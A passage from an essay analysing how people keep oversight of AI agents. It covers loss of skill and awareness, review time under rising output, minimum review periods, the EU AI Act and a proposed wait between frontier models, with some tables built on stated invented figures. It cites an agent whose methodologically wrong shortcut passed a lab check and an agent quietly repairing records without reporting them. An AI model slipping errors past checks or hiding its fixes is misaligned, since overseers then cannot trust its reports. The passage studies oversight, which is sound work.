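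Much of their evidence comes from tasks other than supervising agents. To show that skills decline, they cite the colonoscopy study, a review of students who use chatbots, measurements of brain activity during essay writing and the 1995 navigation experiment. The evidence on agents consists largely of interviews and self-reports, including a blog post and an anonymous post on Reddit. In the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers became distant from the code they had to review, which points to a loss of awareness. But nobody measured how well those developers reviewed code before they used agents, so the interviews can't show a loss of skill.

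Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The first argument is strong. The second is harder to assess without studies that follow the same reviewers over time, and the paper cites none for agents.

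For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's check. The lead researcher found the problem only when the team went through the agent's steps, and called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong."

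In another task, the agent had to work out from video when a fly's leg was on the ground. Ryo first looked at a plot of the left and right leg tips, because a walking fly's legs alternate and the two lines should move in opposite directions. This check would miss some errors. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

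These cases show why a reviewer needs to know the work. A person who had never analysed fly data wouldn't know that the legs should alternate, just as a person who had never done a migration might not ask what happened to the marketing refusals. But the fieldwork doesn't measure any decline. Ryo still had the necessary skill and used it. (The three works on agents are also less independent than they look, since Passi is an author of the interview study, the position paper and the fieldwork.)

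There is some direct evidence that people lose awareness when agents automate routine steps. The claim that they also lose skill is mostly inferred from other fields. That inference is reasonable because the mechanism doesn't depend on what kind of machine does the work, but nobody knows how much skill people lose or how soon.

### Catching up before the decision

A company can address lost awareness at the checkpoint, because the agent waits there. The simplest method is to let the engineer read the record of the work, but this can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read it, and a migration of 100 steps could easily produce a longer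 log.

The operators Bainbridge described took 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for their plant. That range was observed in control rooms, not measured, but it gives a similar order of magnitude. If the same range holds for the migration, catching up could take 30% to 60% of a 50-minute review. The table applies the earlier detection curve for irreversible steps to the remaining minutes.

| Length of review | No catching up needed | 15 minutes to catch up | 30 minutes to catch up |
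|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 78% | 35% | 0% |
| 30 minutes | 86% | 70% | 0% |
| 50 minutes | 89% | 87% | 78% |

A long review can absorb the lost time fairly well, while a short one may end before the engineer is ready to find anything. This is a better argument for long reviews than the experiments on time pressure provide, although it assumes that the engineer can fully catch up in half an hour. (The worked example also showed how much a review suffers when the engineer never does.)

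An engineer who reviews both irreversible steps in one sitting also needs to catch up only once. Catching up takes 30 of the 100 minutes, which leaves 35 for the deletion and 35 for the emails, and the detection rate is 87% for each. If two engineers split the steps and had 50 minutes each, both would spend 30 catching up and have 20 left for review, and the detection rate would be 78% for each step.

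A briefing could shorten this, but there is little evidence about what a good one contains. Bainbridge's account of working storage suggests that a list of facts isn't enough, because experienced operators carry predictions in their heads. So before opening the briefing, the engineer could write down what the new database should look like. Ryo's plot is a good model for the briefing, since it is quick to read and relies on a fact about flies that doesn't come from the agent. For the migration, the briefing might give the number of customers who refused marketing mail, counted in both the old database and the new one. A summary by the agent would be much weaker, given that the tidier display in Grunde-McLaughlin's study made people more confident in their mistakes.

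A briefing should also include problems the agent fixed by itself. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the pilot didn't notice until the autopilot failed as well and the aircraft fell thousands of feet. An agent that repairs 3,000 records without reporting it can hide a fault in the same way, because the final counts will match.

The engineer could instead stay involved by helping to plan the work, though the evidence for this is mixed. The pooled experiments favour leaving the choice of actions to people, but the result for queued tasks suggests that people lose awareness once somebody else carries out the plan. Planning probably helps most when the engineer comes back to make choices along the way, such as settling the doubtful fields before the agent copies any records.

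Another reason for reviewers to keep some contact with the work is that people often discover what they want only by interacting with software, as Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. Somebody may not realise that refunds need human approval until an agent has processed the first four-figure one. An engineer who first sees the migration when it reaches the deletion has had no chance to discover requirements this way, and a briefing can't include requirements that nobody has thought of yet.

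### Staying in practice

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift to counter fading skill. Some operators evidently wanted manual control, since managers at one automated plant had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

An engineer could do the same with a sample of the routine steps, for instance by matching 20 of the 200 database fields before seeing the agent's choices. This would give the engineer practice and some awareness of the current migration. It would be a poor way to find the agent's errors, though. If the agent gets 2% of the fields wrong, a random sample of 20 has only about a 33% chance of including an error.

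Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work too, but only in a list of measures they don't test. The Swedish screening trial offers some indirect support, since its radiologists still read every scan themselves and found more cancers with AI than without. However, the trial wasn't designed to measure skill.

Bainbridge suggested using simulators where manual work isn't practical. Simulators can give people experience of rare events, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge advised teaching general strategies rather than fixed responses. A rehearsal on a copy of the database should contain a different fault each time. Otherwise the engineer may learn to look for one forgotten program and miss other faults. A company may need more of this training as its agents improve, because its engineers will have fewer real problems to learn from.

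Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The two studies they cite for this, from 1996 and 2013, are about monitoring automated systems and controlling several drones, so the evidence again comes from older automation.

Rotation can also work against the other remedies. Moving engineers between agent-run and manual migrations every few months should help them keep their skill. But an engineer who takes over halfway through a migration, though perhaps more rested, knows nothing about step 12 and has to spend the first half hour catching up. A company should therefore rotate engineers between migrations and keep the same engineer on each migration from the plan to the last email.

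## Does the time saved go to the important decisions?

So far, the engineer has had a fixed 100 minutes for the migration, and automated screening has changed only how they are divided. In a real company, the total can change too. Once the routine approvals are gone, the engineer can take on more projects or more agents, and a manager can hire fewer reviewers or bring the deadline forward. The engineer may then give the deletion no more attention than before.

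### More output and more agents

Anthropic lists higher output as a benefit of auto mode. Among its business customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). They chose auto mode themselves, so they may already have been more productive. If a team spends the same total time on review, 25% more pull requests leave 20% less time for each.

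In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually runs three or four sessions at once. One night, an agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the morning.

Some of these customers save their attention for risky steps. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, checks every tool call by hand when a session touches live systems. When Claude reviews a colleague's code, Zhou approves the review before it goes out. Anthropic picked the customers, so we can't tell from their stories how common this is.

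Some of the saved time goes to work that nobody would otherwise have done. According to Interview Query's *27% of Work at Anthropic Now Done by AI*, such work made up 27% of the tasks Anthropic's engineers did with Claude in a 2025 study, and included building dashboards and reviving abandoned ideas. This work may well be useful, but it also gives people more to review.

In a newer study of Anthropic's staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. They call human attention the bottleneck. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, relays their estimates of how long a person would need to read a week of their agents' output: 12 hours in marketing, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than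 the 168 hours in a week.

*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the share of the staff's interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. It also reports that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown. People may make the important decisions in some of these meetings, but the figures don't show whether they do.

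Agents also spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Having an agent wait a day for a decision on a deletion does very little harm, but a manager who sees the wait as waste will want faster approvals.

Companies may also end up with fewer reviewers for each agent, because fewer people are learning to replace today's reviewers. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires at Anthropic.

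### What happened to code review

Code review provides the best data on human attention as agents produce more work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
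|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

By these figures, the number of pull requests with a reviewer's comment grew by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment.

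Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so comments are only a rough measure of how carefully they read. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If the changes that lost their human review were the trivial ones, the company did what the proposal recommends, but the data don't show whether they were.

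The best evidence that people move their time to what matters comes from asking reviewers directly. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Each survey question went to only some of the respondents. 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. While 34% said they set aside more time for review, 36% said they adjust their attention to the risk of a change.

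But the same developers are short of time. Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. One interviewee said that the people who request reviews "want an approval, they don't want a review."

Most respondents said AI made their reviews faster (68%) and better (78%), yet those who used it found it no easier to keep up. This could happen if they spend the saved time on more reviews. Newman and colleagues suggest another explanation, that heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI.

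Data from other companies and projects are less consistent. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites Faros AI's measurements of 22,000 developers. As teams adopted more AI, the time before a first review roughly doubled and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Osmani warns that Faros sells products in this market. In public GitHub projects, by contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests are reviewed less often than people's, but that the gap is narrowing. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) links some ways of using agents in review to shorter delays. How often and how quickly reviews happen is weak evidence of their depth, so these results are compatible with less thorough reviews.

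None of these studies measures how long people spend on an irreversible decision before and after a company automates the routine ones, and no other published study seems to. MASAI's workload result counts readings rather than minutes. A company could get a rough answer from its own records by comparing how long data-deletion requests stayed open on a reviewer's screen before and after the change.

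### From one agent to four

Suppose an engineer supervises one agent, which finishes one job like the migration each day. The engineer spends two hours approving routine steps and 20 minutes on each of the two irreversible ones. If a program takes over the routine approvals, the engineer can split the two hours saved between the irreversible steps and spend 80 minutes on each.

If the engineer takes on four agents, however, there are eight irreversible decisions a day, and each gets the same 20 minutes as before despite the time saved.

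The engineer also has to catch up on four jobs instead of one. If T is the daily reviewing time, N the number of agents, c the minutes needed to catch up on each job and d the number of irreversible decisions per job, the minutes left for each decision are

$$m = \frac{T - cN}{dN}$$

The table assumes 15 minutes of catching up per job after automation. It uses the invented figures given earlier for irreversible steps, with a 5% chance of a fault and the same detection curve.

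| Arrangement | Minutes per irreversible decision | Detection rate | Faults missed in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, before automation | 20 | 78% | 2.2 |
| One agent, after | 72.5 | 90% | 1.0 |
| Two agents, after | 32.5 | 87% | 2.7 |
| Four agents, after | 12.5 | 64% | 14.3 |

(The first row assumes that an engineer who approved every step needs no catching up, which is generous.)

Four agents do four times as much work, but the engineer misses about 60% more faults per job than before automation. If catching up takes 30 minutes, only five minutes remain for each decision and the detection rate is 35%. With two agents, the company gets twice as much work done and the engineer misses fewer faults per job than before automation. The company can therefore use part of the time saved to produce more, as long as it decides how much.

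### Protecting the time

By the same formula, a reviewer who should have at least m minutes for each decision can supervise at most T/(c + dm) agents. With the figures above, an engineer can supervise two agents at 20 minutes per decision, but only one at 50 minutes. A cap on irreversible decisions per day would be more precise, because agents differ in how many they need, and an agent that spends the night improving a test score may need none.

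A company can also require a minimum review period, such as 50 minutes, before anyone can approve the deletion. This removes the advantage of clicking quickly, but the engineer can open the request and work on something else until the button becomes active. The wait is more useful if the engineer has to produce something in that time, such as the result of a restore test. The project schedule also has to include the review period, because if the deadline was already too early, the engineer will spend those 50 minutes under pressure to approve.

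Requiring a second approver can reduce the number of faults caught, because it takes up the same limited review time. Suppose two engineers with four agents each must also approve each other's irreversible steps. Each then has eight jobs to catch up on and 16 decisions to make, which leaves 2.5 minutes per decision. Even if they check independently, together they catch only 36% of the faults, compared with 64% for one engineer with 12.5 minutes per decision. With two agents each, the second approver makes almost no difference (87% either way). A company that wants two approvals for a deletion has to reduce the number of agents or add reviewers.

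When reviewers run out of time, the system must not approve the request for them. The company in He's study began approving some pull requests automatically after an AI review, which may be reasonable for code that developers can easily revert. But for the deletion, the agent should wait until a reviewer answers, and the software has to block it until then as strictly as if the reviewer had refused.

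Reviewers seem to prefer better requests to more hours. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 41% of respondents had used or seen a rule that authors check their own work before asking for review, and 27% ranked it among the two most helpful measures. Only 31% had used or seen more people or hours assigned to review, and 11% ranked that among the two most helpful. In the migration, a similar rule could prevent the agent from requesting the deletion until it has attached the access logs and the restore test result.

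### When waiting does the damage

Time reserved for human review can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose an agent notices that an intruder is copying the company's 40,000 customer records at 1,000 a minute. The intruder will have all of them in 40 minutes. If the agent waits for a 50-minute review before acting, it will be too late to stop the copying, and nobody can get the copies back.

The company can prepare for this by letting the agent take steps without asking if they are easy to undo, such as disconnecting the database. A person can then decide whether to wipe the affected server, which would also destroy the evidence of the break-in. If a request for approval times out in an emergency, the system should choose whichever option is easier to reverse, which may mean acting without approval.

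When both options are irreversible, the review should be shorter. With the earlier figures, the engineer should decide after about eight minutes if each minute of delay does 1 unit of harm. If each minute does more than 2.25 units, any review does more harm than good.

An exception for emergencies is easy to abuse, because a late project also feels urgent. The company should write down in advance what counts as an emergency, let the permission expire after an hour or so, and have someone outside the project review each use afterwards.

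### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

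Article 14 sets no minimum review time and no cap on how many systems or cases one person may oversee. Its most specific rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could argue that someone with 1.2 seconds per case can't oversee anything effectively, but the Act doesn't say this explicitly.

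The duties also don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that migrates a customer database probably isn't a high-risk system, so the company would have to protect its engineer's time voluntarily.

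### A wait between AI models

AI developers face the same choice on a larger scale. If a new model speeds up their research, they can use the saved time to examine it more carefully or to build the next one sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build its successor. He also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

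The wait is in effect a minimum review period. By METR's figure, agents' time horizons double every 3.6 months, so a wait of 60 to 90 days lasts about 55% to 80% of one doubling period. That is long enough for tests that take weeks, but too short to reveal harms that appear only after a year of use. As with the locked database, the wait is only useful if somebody learns something from it, so the outside testing matters at least as much as the length of the wait.

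David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. The objection has some merit when applied to the assessments and the testing, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It is weaker when applied to the wait, which would mainly hold back the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and give their rivals time to catch up. Knowing who profits from the rule also doesn't settle whether 60 days of testing would find dangerous faults.

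The harm caused by delay is a more serious objection. A stronger model might find security flaws before attackers do or speed up medical research, and some people would be harmed by getting those benefits three months later. If a developer not covered by the law keeps working, the others may never regain their lead. An emergency exception could reduce these harms, but somebody other than the developer would have to grant it, since nearly every competing developer can claim that its work is urgent.
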